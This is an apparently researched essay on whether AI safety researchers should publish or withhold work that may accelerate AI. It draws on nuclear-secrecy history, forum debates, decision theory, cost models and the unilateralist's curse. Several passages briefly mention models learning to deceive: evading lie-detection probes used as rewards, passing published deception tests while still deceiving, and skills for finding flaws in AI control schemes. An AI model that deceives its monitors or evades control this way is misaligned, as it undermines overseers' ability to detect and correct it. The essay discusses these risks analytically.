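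The American measurement might still have made Bothe suspect impurities. Werner Heisenberg had predicted that pure carbon would absorb about 3 millibarns, and when Bothe got 7.5 he concluded that the prediction was wrong. But Wilhelm Hanle, another physicist in the German project, found the boron within months, though Bothe apparently never heard of it directly. Germany lacked clean coke, which a published paper could not have supplied.

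Physicists disagree about whether a reactor could have worked with Bothe's graphite. One earlier analysis concluded that it could, in which case the secrecy would have mattered more. The secrecy may have delayed the German project, but nobody can now be very confident that it was decisive.

Szilard's secrecy also held back unusually little work, because the people who needed the measurement were planning the reactor and already had it. When an alignment researcher withholds a result, most of the people who could use it to make AI safer have to do without it. Szilard also had one obvious rival to worry about, whereas an AI paper may help dozens of companies.

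### Rules that bind everyone

Szilard had tried something more ambitious the year before and failed. In early 1939 several physicists in the United States and Britain were willing to hold back their measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published its own measurements that spring, and the others then saw little point in waiting.

Suppose ten groups each have a 20% chance of finding and publishing a certain result this year. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If one group keeps quiet, the chance falls only to 87%. If a law stops nine of them and the tenth ignores it, the chance falls to 20%. In the simple model, a general ban can lengthen the lead time itself, which one author's silence cannot do.

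A law also puts rival groups under the same restrictions. MIRI expected to lose recruits and donors because of its secrecy, since they could easily go to groups that published. And a law can apply directly to capabilities research, so safety researchers need not try to slow AI down by hiding their own work.

MIRI itself has moved in this direction. In January 2024 it announced that its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that it should be illegal to go on publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, but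 did not mention publishing papers.

The most detailed of these proposals came from MIRI's technical governance team in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, and would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Limiting computing power alone would not be enough, because better algorithms would let developers build the same model with less. The team acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. Peter Barnett, a member of the team, had earlier worked alongside Kwa under Soares's rules on secrecy.

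Such a ban would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but a small group can develop a better algorithm without conspicuous equipment. Some cases would also be hard to classify. An official deciding whether the ban covered Goodfire's method would face the same uncertainty as Byrnes, but the official's decision would bind everybody.

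## What speaks for sharing everything?

Some people think a safety researcher who isn't trying to build more powerful AI should publish without weighing each result. In their view, secrecy does a lot of damage to safety research because the field is small, and it barely slows down capabilities research, which has many more people. Leake saw the same imbalance as a reason for silence.

### How much safety research speeds up AI

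As the previous section explained, a paper that saves both fields the same amount of work speeds up the smaller one more. A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought this mattered far more than anything else on their list, and that people who have decided not to work on capabilities can probably ignore side effects altogether. Many engineers are struggling to get more out of current training methods, so someone who isn't trying is unlikely to succeed by accident.

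Christiano gave rough estimates for this argument in an exchange with Hendrycks. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Adding the same number of people to capabilities research might speed it up by only 3%, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work and progress also depends on computing power.

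He also thought that avoiding side effects could sacrifice too much safety. Suppose one project yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, while another yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. If a unit of capabilities does X times as much harm as a unit of safety does good, the first project has a net benefit of 10 − X, which is greater than the second project's 1 whenever X is below 9.

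One commenter objected that safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas, and mentioned Christiano's own work on human feedback. Christiano replied that AI researchers overrate clever ideas compared with paying for larger models. He thought people concerned about safety had sped up AI mainly by correcting that mistake early, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they had done this deliberately, so GPT-3 was not a side effect of safety research.

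A critic commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought the effect could be much larger, and guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities research by about 10%. If AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, a 10% speedup would bring it forward by about 11 months, and a 1% speedup by about five weeks. Nobody in either discussion had measured the effect.

The critic pointed out that many machine-learning courses use Chris Olah's articles on interpretability, and took this as a sign that the articles make people better engineers. The commenter who favoured publishing thought teachers chose them because they were interesting and well presented, and gave odds of about 4 to 1 that none of the articles would be among the ten readings good engineers recommended most. The critic was willing to bet against that only at favourable odds.

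*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* reports some consensus that safety researchers needn't worry much about side effects on AI capabilities. Its best argument is that somebody else will probably do the same work within six months. But in the simple model, a short lead time only makes the decision less important.

A better argument is that companies already work so hard on general capabilities that outsiders can add little. It comes from a commenter on *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026) who tries to make models better at philosophy. The commenter worries more about skills that would help an AI seize power but that no company is trying to produce, such as finding flaws in the schemes developers use to keep AI under control. A single researcher could make a large difference to skills like these.

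The post rejects part of this reasoning. Its author thinks it is inconsistent to believe that skills useful for alignment are easy to improve, that they overlap with general capabilities, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements to general capabilities. The commenter replied that one of the few living speakers of Ainu could make models much better at debating ethics in that language without being able to improve their ethical debates in English, even though the two skills overlap heavily.

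The example shows that the three claims can all be true, but only if the neglected part of a skill can be improved separately. It also suggests that authors should think harder about work far from companies' usual interests than about work close to them.

### Tools that improve through use

1a3orn, the commenter who compared interpretability to car engineering, favored openness for a different reason. Software for building neural networks became powerful because thousands of people used it, complained about it, corrected a line of its documentation or rewrote large parts of it. 1a3orn expected interpretability tools to improve in the same way, with each small change improving some aspect of them by perhaps 10%.

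Small improvements compound. If a closed group makes five improvements of 10% to the same quality of a tool, the tool becomes 1.6 times as good, whereas 20 such improvements by an open community make it 6.7 times as good. The numbers of improvements are invented, and real changes often help with different things, but the example shows how a tool could lose most of its potential value through secrecy even if no major insight is withheld.

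1a3orn acknowledged that interpretability probably also depends on some large insights. A closed group of good researchers might find those just as quickly. The argument is therefore strongest for software, datasets and documentation, and weaker for a theoretical discovery that a few people could develop privately.

Another commenter used 1a3orn's argument to predict that open interpretability would steer developers towards models that people can understand. James Payor replied that someone could build AGI from well-understood components and still not understand the AGI.

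### What withholding costs

In *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, 307th objected to individual withdrawal because it leaves the remaining AI researchers less concerned about safety on average. 307th did not object to government enforcement or voluntary coordination, because these affect different people. Enforcement reaches a large group that nobody selected for its concern about AI, and voluntary coordination can include only organisations that are already worried.

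307th thought that withholding alignment research does three kinds of damage. First, it makes the research worse, because researchers talk to each other less freely and avoid topics that might improve capabilities. 307th argued that nobody can work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning how to build a general intelligence. If so, researchers who avoid everything relevant to capabilities will also avoid the work most likely to succeed.

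In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that if alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, they might do no engineering at all, and would then struggle greatly to put their ideas into practice. Conjecture wanted a higher standard of proof for claims that alignment requires advancing capabilities. It warned that the later effects of such work are easy to miss, and that there are too few alignment researchers to refute every argument for doing it.

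The second kind of damage is isolation. An alignment method protects nobody unless developers use it. One commenter, an engineer, divided the task into finding a solution, getting every leading company to adopt it, and making sure nobody later builds an equally powerful unaligned model. The engineer doubted that a small group "carefully not talking to anyone else" could do the first, and was certain it couldn't do the other two. This is a good reason to release a finished method, though a group could still keep earlier, more speculative ideas private.

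Byrnes agreed that alignment research goes better and faster when people share it freely. He added that publishing most of it may not be enough, because the unpublished part may be essential. But he doubted that alignment researchers need to work with the newest models, so he saw isolation from the companies as less of a disadvantage.

The third is lost credibility. Governments are more likely to act on warnings from respected AI researchers, and people become respected by publishing AI research. 307th gave Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio as examples and feared that if worried people stopped publishing, most future AI professors would be people who aren't worried.

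A commenter replied that Russell and Bengio are credible largely because they don't work for leading AI companies. The commenter said that nobody had asked people to avoid the kind of research or writing that had convinced the two men, and that open criticism of dangerous work had probably attracted Russell. The commenter also thought the loss of new professors would take decades to matter. 307th expected the effect to come sooner, but agreed that most of the remaining disagreement was about timelines.

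The credibility argument is mainly about capabilities research, so it gives less support to publishing alignment work. One example in the thread is more relevant. A commenter thought MIRI no longer led the discussion of AI safety, partly because it had published little of significance in AI since the mid-2010s. Someone else thought MIRI had made a reasonable bet on research over communication while it was optimistic about its ideas. MIRI's influence may also have declined because the field grew.

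### The interpretability debate of 2023

Hobbhahn and Chan opened their post with the usual reasons to publish. Alignment probably needs many people who can build on each other's work, and newcomers rarely see documents that circulate privately. Academics need publications for their careers. People also check their work more carefully when they expect others to read it. Hobbhahn and Chan still recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first, and asked other researchers for their opinions.

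The answer most favourable to sharing came from Richard, a researcher who gave only his first name. He would publish almost all work on the mechanisms inside models, because so many other things were more worrying. He suspected that people who objected were following a moral rule against contributing to harm and had not compared the likely effects. The critic who thought norms could change the speed of capabilities research by 10% did compare them, and estimated that such a change could raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%. If that estimate is roughly right, publication norms deserve more concern than Richard gave them.

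Neel Nanda thought researchers should worry less about what to publish and more about what to work on. He wanted the field to admire people for understanding models, and would be sad if it admired them for making models perform better. He accepted that a large field would include academics excited about capabilities, and called "do no harm" an unrealistic standard.

Nanda also discussed using interpretability to improve training with human feedback, which he expected to help both capabilities and alignment. He thought it important to try because it might break the interpretability tools and make a model's failures harder to notice. Goodfire's training method, published three years later, is close to this idea. His position therefore favours publishing some work that clearly makes models better, if it also teaches people something they need to know about safety.

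Stephen Casper similarly advised that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. He observed that many methods that make a model easier to understand also make it perform worse, and he considered it especially important to publish those. He also thought interpretability might matter little to engineers anyway.

307th argued that promising alignment work will have implications for capabilities. If so, researchers who followed Casper's advice might abandon the work that matters most. The advice also requires people to foresee the danger when they choose a project. Lucius, an alignment researcher who also gave only his first name in the post, expected that people would often learn only years after publication which insights had mainly helped capabilities.

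Lucius, the researcher who thought alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, believed interpretability had been harmless only because it was still so weak. He apparently also wrote a similar comment in the discussion, comparing the field to quantum mechanics, which cannot be divided into one part for building reactors and another for building bombs.

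Later evidence partly supports Lucius. Potts wrote in 2025 that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models, and Goodfire has since provided an example. But if a tenfold better understanding of models makes both the benefit and the harm ten times larger, the decision about whether to publish stays the same under the simple model. Lucius's argument makes that decision more important, but it favours withholding only if the harm was already larger than the benefit, or grows faster.

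The commenter who favoured publishing gave a different answer to a related question about a tool that could explain an entire network. The commenter said that publishing interpretability research is useful because it speeds up the field, but that such a tool would mean the field had almost finished its work. The usual reason for publishing would then no longer apply.

James Payor was the most opposed to publishing. He admired Anthropic's research on how transformers work internally, including the discovery of induction heads, but thought publishing it had probably been "pretty harmful". He thought capabilities researchers give the most prestige to work that helps them, so a safety field that seeks their approval will drift towards capabilities work. He preferred to recruit people by inviting them to workshops.

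Another researcher replied that Anthropic's work could attract many talented people to interpretability, which would be a huge benefit. Payor answered that the work had also inspired people to design Hyena, and that improving a model is easier than understanding it. But he acknowledged that little had happened yet in either direction.

An academic at the University of Melbourne questioned whether withholding research would reduce the number of useful papers available to capabilities researchers. Academics in machine learning will publish something, because their careers depend on it. If alignment offers them interesting problems and publishable results, some will work on it and do less capabilities research. This is a good argument for letting newcomers to the field publish, but it doesn't apply to someone who already works full-time on alignment and would otherwise keep a result private.

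### What outsiders can check

Openness also lets others check what AI developers do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness would be bad for humanity because it would intensify the race to build AGI. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explained that he had changed his mind because he now thought rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and the Chinese government would find out what American companies were doing anyway. He noted that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

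Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after achieving it, and expected them to hide AGI for longer. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system was safe. They might overlook a flaw that outsiders would have found, and they or their leaders could use the system to take power.

He proposed that companies publish how well their internal models perform and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them. Companies would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly. He expected this to bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thought companies and governments tend to exaggerate that downside.

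One commenter doubted that openness would do much to spread power. They argued that whoever chooses a superintelligent AI's goals would still hold the power, even if everybody knew about it, and that no existing procedure could faithfully combine all of humanity's preferences into those goals. This objection doesn't affect Kokotajlo's other argument, since outsiders could still find mistakes in a safety case.

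Kokotajlo would keep the models' weights, the internal numbers needed to run a copy, secret. He wanted companies to reveal what their models can do and why they consider them safe, which they can do without explaining how to train a better model. His argument therefore applies best to test results, safety cases and reports of failures.

The two kinds of information are not always separable, though. Suppose a developer uses a probe for false statements as a reward in training. The model might become more truthful, or it might learn to produce falsehoods that the probe misses. An outsider who knows only that the probe rarely flags a statement cannot tell which happened. To judge the safety claim, the outsider needs to know that the developer used the probe in training, but disclosing this also points other developers to the method.

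### When disclosure helps defenders

Advocates of openness often appeal to computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether the same reasoning works for AI research that somebody could misuse.

Attackers gain most from a publication if they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Defenders gain if the knowledge is new to them, if it helps them find a defence, and if people can adopt that defence without too much expense or effort. Software tends to meet the last two conditions, because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the correction to every user automatically.

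A published flaw in a lock can be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to replace the system with one that had no master key, and each affected building would have needed its own replacement.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often resembles the second case. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that is hard to give up. Automatic detection may not solve the problem either. Grover is a program that writes fake news. When its developers filtered its articles with a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect.

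Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately left other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, out of their analysis. They noted that openness lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are working on, which is necessary to hold those laboratories accountable.

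Their paper is about deliberate misuse, but they suggest that the framework could also cover careless use. In the case of capabilities externalities, the careless users would be developers who make their models more powerful without making them safe enough. A paper that reveals a weakness in a safety method helps if developers can fix the weakness by retraining their models, but a paper that makes training cheaper gives them nothing to fix. The developers who gain most may be those just behind the leaders, who have enough computing power to use the idea but are unlikely to find it soon themselves.

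Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish the result anyway. They want each researcher to ask which decision he or she would like the whole field to make. If several groups have the same dangerous result and each assumes another will publish it, they may all publish something they would have preferred to keep secret.

For ordinary safety work, the same question favours sharing, because a field in which everybody withheld everything could hardly function. For a dangerous result, it may favour secrecy. It can also mislead an author whose rivals follow a different policy, as Joliot's group did in 1939.

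### How many exceptions the advocates allow

Hardly anyone in these debates would publish everything. Richard said "almost all", and Nanda's narrower question about direct help to capabilities also allows for exceptions. The commenter who thought side effects probably don't matter agreed that it's reasonable to hold back interpretability research if its author strongly suspects it advances capabilities. Christiano had more sympathy for objections to building larger models to study their safety sooner.

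The commenter 307th comes closest to supporting a rule of sharing everything without exception. 307th described working on AI capabilities as strongly positive and expected alignment to be fairly easy. Someone who holds those beliefs has little reason to withhold even a plain capabilities advance, but most people who worry about capabilities externalities don't hold them.

Some research is worth withholding even if it wouldn't speed up AI. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that if researchers publish every test for deception, developers may train their models to pass those tests. The models could still deceive people in ways nobody had thought to test for. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommend keeping some tests in reserve, which a rule to share everything would forbid.

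The arguments from the size of the field, from tools and from isolation are about typical papers. They make a good case that publishing all safety research is better than publishing none, but they don't rule out exceptions. Suppose 99 papers each do 1 unit of good and one does 50 units of harm. Publishing all 100 is worth +49, publishing none is worth 0, and withholding only the harmful paper is worth +99, if somebody can recognise it in advance without also holding back many of the others.

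## When does a rule do better than judgement?

Picking out the harmful papers takes time, and people will make mistakes. If the mistakes are frequent or serious enough, a crude rule does better than judging each paper carefully.

### Choosing how to decide

*Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) sets out a theory of when to judge case by case and when to use another strategy. People make a second-order decision when they settle in advance how to handle a series of decisions, for instance by adopting a rule or delegating to somebody else. The theory recommends the strategy that minimises the combined burden of making decisions and harm from errors. If reaching the right answer imposed no burden, people should judge every case separately, unless they also needed to plan ahead.

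The strategies differ in when they require thought. A rule takes a lot of thought beforehand and very little once a case arises. Delegating takes little at either time, because the delegate does the thinking. Byrnes thinks hard about each result when he has it, so in the theory's terms he delegates the decision to his future self.

Firm rules suit people who face many similar decisions, who need to plan, and who trust themselves to write a good rule and keep it. A company that publishes dozens of similar safety tests a year meets these conditions better than a theorist who has one unusual idea every few years.

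Small, reversible steps are better when people lack information and fear consequences they cannot foresee. Sunstein (2023), in a later version of *Second-Order Decisions*, cites computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Participants tried to solve the problems of a simulated region through measures such as improving cattle care and drilling wells. Most eventually caused a calamity because they missed the side effects of their actions. Those who succeeded took small steps and watched what happened. An author cannot take back a publication, but can show a result to three people before showing it to thirty. Sunstein points out that small steps also amount to a large temporary decision in favour of the status quo. Here, that means most safety researchers go without the result in the meantime.

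Delegating makes sense when someone trustworthy has the time and expertise, especially if the person delegating finds it unusually hard to take responsibility. But finding a delegate takes effort, and the delegate may dislike the job or do it badly.

People can also choose a presumption, which is the theory's name for what AI researchers call a default. Unlike a rule with exceptions, a presumption settles what to do when nobody knows whether an exception applies. An author who cannot tell whether a result would speed up AI cannot apply the rule "publish, except when a result would speed up AI", but can go ahead under the presumption "publish unless somebody shows that it would speed up AI".

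### What it costs to write a rule

Lawyers describe a similar choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard, because somebody has to decide what was reasonable each time. "Publish if the benefits outweigh the harms" is also a standard.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more effort to write than standards but less to apply, so they are worth writing when similar cases keep coming up. Suppose a group writes a rule that lets 60% of its papers skip review, and each review takes 0.1 units of effort. The rule saves 0.06 units per paper on average. If it took 3 units to write, the savings match that effort after 50 papers. A laboratory that produces 100 papers a year reaches that point in six months, but an author who produces five a year needs ten years.

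A rule will probably go out of date if the right answer changes quickly. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, argues that standards, which leave room for case-by-case judgement, work better in such situations. Leaving a safety device off a product may be reasonable one year and negligent the next, because the device has become cheaper. Similarly, a group might have exempted all probes from review when people used them only to monitor models. After Goodfire used probes as a reward in training, the group would have had to rewrite its rule.

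### Costs without a common unit

Sunstein warns that there is "no simple metric" for adding up the costs of deciding and the costs of error. The costs of deciding include time, money, anxiety, guilt and the expectation of regret. Errors also differ in kind. There is no agreed way to compare a month of faster AI development with a safety project that never started, or either of them with a month of distress for a researcher.

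The theory therefore favours no strategy in general. Sunstein (2006), in *Problems with Minimalism*, makes a similar point about judges who prefer narrow rulings that fit the facts of one case. Such rulings leave hard decisions to other people and may lead to more errors, so a general preference for them is no easier to defend than a general preference for rules. Whether Byrnes's general preference for case-by-case judgement is right likewise depends on how many papers are harmful, how harmful they are and how well people recognise them.

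### A hundred papers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety researchers write 100 papers, of which 10 are harmful. Publishing a harmful paper causes a loss of 20 units, withholding a harmless one causes a loss of 1, and reviewing a paper causes a loss of 0.1. A reviewer with 70% accuracy correctly classifies 70% of the harmful papers and 70% of the harmless ones.

| Policy | Harmful papers published | Harmless papers withheld | Reviewing | Total cost |
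|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold everything | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Share everything | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Review everything, 70% accuracy | 60 | 27 | 10 | 97 |
| Review everything, 80% accuracy | 40 | 18 | 10 | 68 |
| Publish 60 clearly harmless papers, review 40 at 70% | 60 | 9 | 4 | 73 |
| The same, but 2 of the 60 are harmful | 88 | 9.6 | 4 | about 102 |

A reviewer who is right 70% of the time does slightly worse than a rule to withhold everything. Given 90 harmless papers and 10 harmful ones, the reviewer clears 63 harmless papers and 3 harmful ones. If each harmless paper published adds 1 unit of value, each harmful one removes 20, and the reviewing effort uses up 10, the result is a net loss of 7, compared with zero for withholding everything. At 80% accuracy, the reviewer clears 72 harmless papers and only 2 harmful ones, for a net gain of 22. The two policies break even at an accuracy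 of just over 72%.

Combining a rule with judgement may help less than it first appears to. If everyone can see that 60 of the papers are harmless, publishing them without review lowers the total loss from 97 units to 73. But 18 of those 24 units come from assuming that a reviewer would have wrongly withheld 18 of the papers, which is unlikely if they are clearly harmless. The true reduction may be closer to the 6 units that come from skipping review. The remaining 40 papers may also be harder to judge. If reviewers judge only 60% of them correctly, the total rises from 73 to 96.

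The combination also depends on keeping harmful papers out of the unreviewed group. If one gets in, the total is about 87, still slightly better than withholding everything. If two do, the total is about 102, and reviewing every paper would have been better.

### Which numbers decide the result

The best policy depends on how many papers are harmful. If only 2 of the 100 are harmful, sharing everything leads to a loss of 40 and withholding everything to a loss of 98. Reviewing leads to a loss of about 51 at 70% accuracy and 38 at 80%, so even a fairly good reviewer barely improves on a rule to share everything. Under these assumptions, sharing everything is better than withholding everything whenever fewer than 5 papers in 100 are harmful.

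The size of the harm matters just as much. If each harmful paper does 100 units of harm instead of 20, a reviewer must be right about 93% of the time to do better than a rule of withholding everything. So people who expect a rare catastrophe can reasonably prefer that rule, even if they think highly of the reviewers.

Accuracy is also too crude a measure, because publishing a harmful paper does much more damage than holding back a harmless one. A suspicious reviewer might catch 9 of the 10 harmful papers but clear only half of the harmless ones. This reviewer is right about 54 papers out of 100, yet the total loss is 75, compared with 97 for the reviewer who is right about 70. A group that wants to improve its decisions should first find out how often its reviewers miss harmful papers.

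A group can measure only one of these numbers, the burden of reviewing. Nobody knows the share of harmful papers, the harm each one does or how accurately reviewers recognise them. Even the burden of reviewing is less certain if it includes the reported stress. If it is 0.5 units per paper instead of 0.1, reviewing everything at 80% accuracy leads to a total loss of 108, which is worse than withholding everything.

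The example helps people find out what they disagree about, though it can't show which policy is right. Someone who favours sharing everything and someone who favours withholding everything may have the same opinion of reviewers and disagree only about whether 2% or 10% of papers are harmful.

### The unilateralist's curse

In the cases so far, one person or group decides whether to publish each paper. When several people independently have the same result, any one of them can publish it, so the person most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

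Suppose N researchers have the same harmful result, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten researchers and p at 10%, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With five researchers it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. This holds even if none of them is selfish, careless or biased towards publishing. The outcome depends on the group's highest estimate, which gets further from the truth as the group grows, although a large group's average estimate tends to be accurate because individual errors cancel out.

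Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the mechanism secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was making the Cold War worse. It is still unclear whether they were wrong. An earlier case turned out worse. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one person to do it. In 1859, a landowner imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants devastated large areas of farmland.

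The unilateralist's curse does not apply when only one person has a result, which may be the usual situation for obscure alignment ideas. But co-authors and everyone who has seen a draft also have the result, so asking nine colleagues whether it is safe to publish adds nine people who could publish it.

The same formula applies when any one person can block a paper, but the result is too little publishing instead of too much. If a harmless paper needs the approval of ten reviewers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%.

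### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest approach is for researchers to share their evidence and reasoning, which may lead them to agree on whether to publish. But they may not know who else has the result, and describing it to find out could spread dangerous information. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same arguments.

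Researchers can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction know that the winner is usually the person who overestimated the prize most, so they bid less than they think the prize is worth. Likewise, a researcher can ask how good publication would look if everyone else with the result had decided against it. In one version of the model, where errors are about as large as the real differences between results, a lone researcher should publish whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two researchers, each should publish only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

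In the example of ten researchers, each would have to cut the chance of a mistake from 10% to about 1% to bring the group's risk down to 10%. The extra caution would delay few good results, since only one person has to publish those. Even if each researcher were so cautious that they published a good result only half the time, the chance that all ten would withhold it would be about 0.1%. But if only one researcher stayed silent, the group's risk would fall only from 65% to 61%.

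The third remedy is to let the group decide, whatever its members privately believe. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an absurd rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the curse. Only one person's mistake could then lead to publication, so the risk would be 10%. A majority vote does much better, because at least six of the ten would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. Researchers who can't hold a vote can imagine one and publish only if they expect to win it.

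The vote looks this good only because the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. All 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases if their errors were independent, but this happened in about 1.5% of cases when their errors were strongly correlated.

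Researchers who read the same forums and trust the same few people probably make correlated mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the possibility that people who consult the same few AI models will also share those models' errors, leaving a large crowd with only a few independent opinions. Correlated mistakes also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If all ten researchers always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be 10%, and a vote would not lower it.

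Deciding who may vote is difficult too. Some researchers avoid a line of work because they think it is dangerous, so they never obtain the result. A vote among those who could publish it therefore leaves out the people most likely to object. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem and ask whether everyone affected should have a say, but they do not settle either issue.

### Objections to conformity

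Many people in history were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not be better off if everybody had followed their principle in the past. But they add that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg.

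"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also says that strong pressure to conform may once have kept people from acting alone, in which case the curse helped to offset that pressure. The paper suggests that this pressure is now weak in science, which rewards originality and being first.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues against a general principle of conformity. Its author thinks that loyalty, punishment, lack of funding and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things still hold people back in most areas, and that such a principle would slow progress further. On this view, people who want someone not to act should point to a specific harm. One commenter replied that some new technologies could have irreversible consequences, which makes past experience a poor guide. Another proposed "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally",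 because a group can learn from its members' opinions only if the members form them independently.

Universities reward AI safety researchers for publishing first, while some of their colleagues disapprove of publishing anything that might speed up AI. An academic who has heard no objections to publishing probably needs the warning about the curse more than a nervous newcomer who has heard little but objections.

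Another commenter noted that the model assumes everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only because of errors. But some people in the debate about publishing think faster AI is good. If 307th published a result that Leake would have withheld, it might be because their values differ, and the model offers no way to decide which of them should defer to the other.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but could have side effects should pass it on, because drug development has many later stages that test for such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI is all three. If a paper describes a way to make training cheaper, engineers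 will test whether the method works, but they won't reject it for making models more powerful, because that is what they want.

### What rules do besides preventing mistakes

A rule can be worth having even when it leads to no fewer mistakes than judgement, partly because people interpret ambiguous facts in their own favour. Korobkin describes experiments in which people read about a lawsuit and played either the plaintiff or the defendant. Each side thought the same facts favoured its own case. Authors who want credit for a paper can easily read ambiguous evidence about its dangers in the same way. A clear rule, such as "no paper that reports a cheaper way to train", leaves them less to interpret.

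A rule also helps when each decision looks harmless but together they do harm. One cigarette does almost no damage, which is why people who want to stop smoking adopt a rule instead of weighing each cigarette. The same reasoning supports a rule to withhold research, but only if the typical paper does net harm.

A vague standard can also make people too cautious. Korobkin notes that if the law tells drivers only to go at a reasonable speed, cautious drivers will go much more slowly than safety requires. A clear exemption for newcomers' first projects would prevent similar overcaution about publishing.

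A rule can protect authors from unfair blame after publication. Once something has gone wrong, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was. If a paper turns out to have sped up AI, critics may conclude that any sensible author would have foreseen it. An author who followed an agreed rule can at least show that the paper met the rule's conditions.

Rules also help people who work together. A doctoral student who joins a project needs to know whether the results will be published, because two years of unpublished work could end an academic career. A rule lets the student find out before starting, whereas with case-by-case judgement the student learns the decision only when the work is finished, and the supervisor may change it.

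Outsiders can check whether a group followed a rule more easily than whether it judged well. A promise to withhold a kind of research is easier to check than a promise to share everything, because anyone can see a paper that breaks the first promise, while outsiders may never learn of a result that was kept secret. Confirming that a group kept its rule does not show that the rule was a good one.

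AI developers face the same choice when they decide how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's document on its AI model's conduct, says that clear rules make the most sense when errors have severe consequences, when individual judgement may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. It still favours judgement for most purposes, with a small number of absolute prohibitions, because rules fail in situations nobody anticipated. Decisions about publishing AI research arguably meet the first two conditions, but they also involve many situations nobody anticipated.

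The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer is wary of some of these arguments. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he says that people often overstate how much certainty and predictability rules provide, and he treats rules mainly as a way of allocating power. A rule to withhold research moves the decision from authors to whoever wrote the rule. That is an improvement if the rule-writers know more than the authors or have less to gain from publishing. It may do harm if they understand the work less well, or if nobody can remove them when they are wrong.

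### When the rule is plainly wrong

Every rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit mention a ban on dogs in restaurants that would keep out a police dog searching for a bomb. Enforcing the ban would be a mistake even if it is good in general, and the person at the door can see that at once. Similarly, a researcher has little reason to withhold a warning that a widely used safety method has stopped working merely because a rule covers all research on that method.

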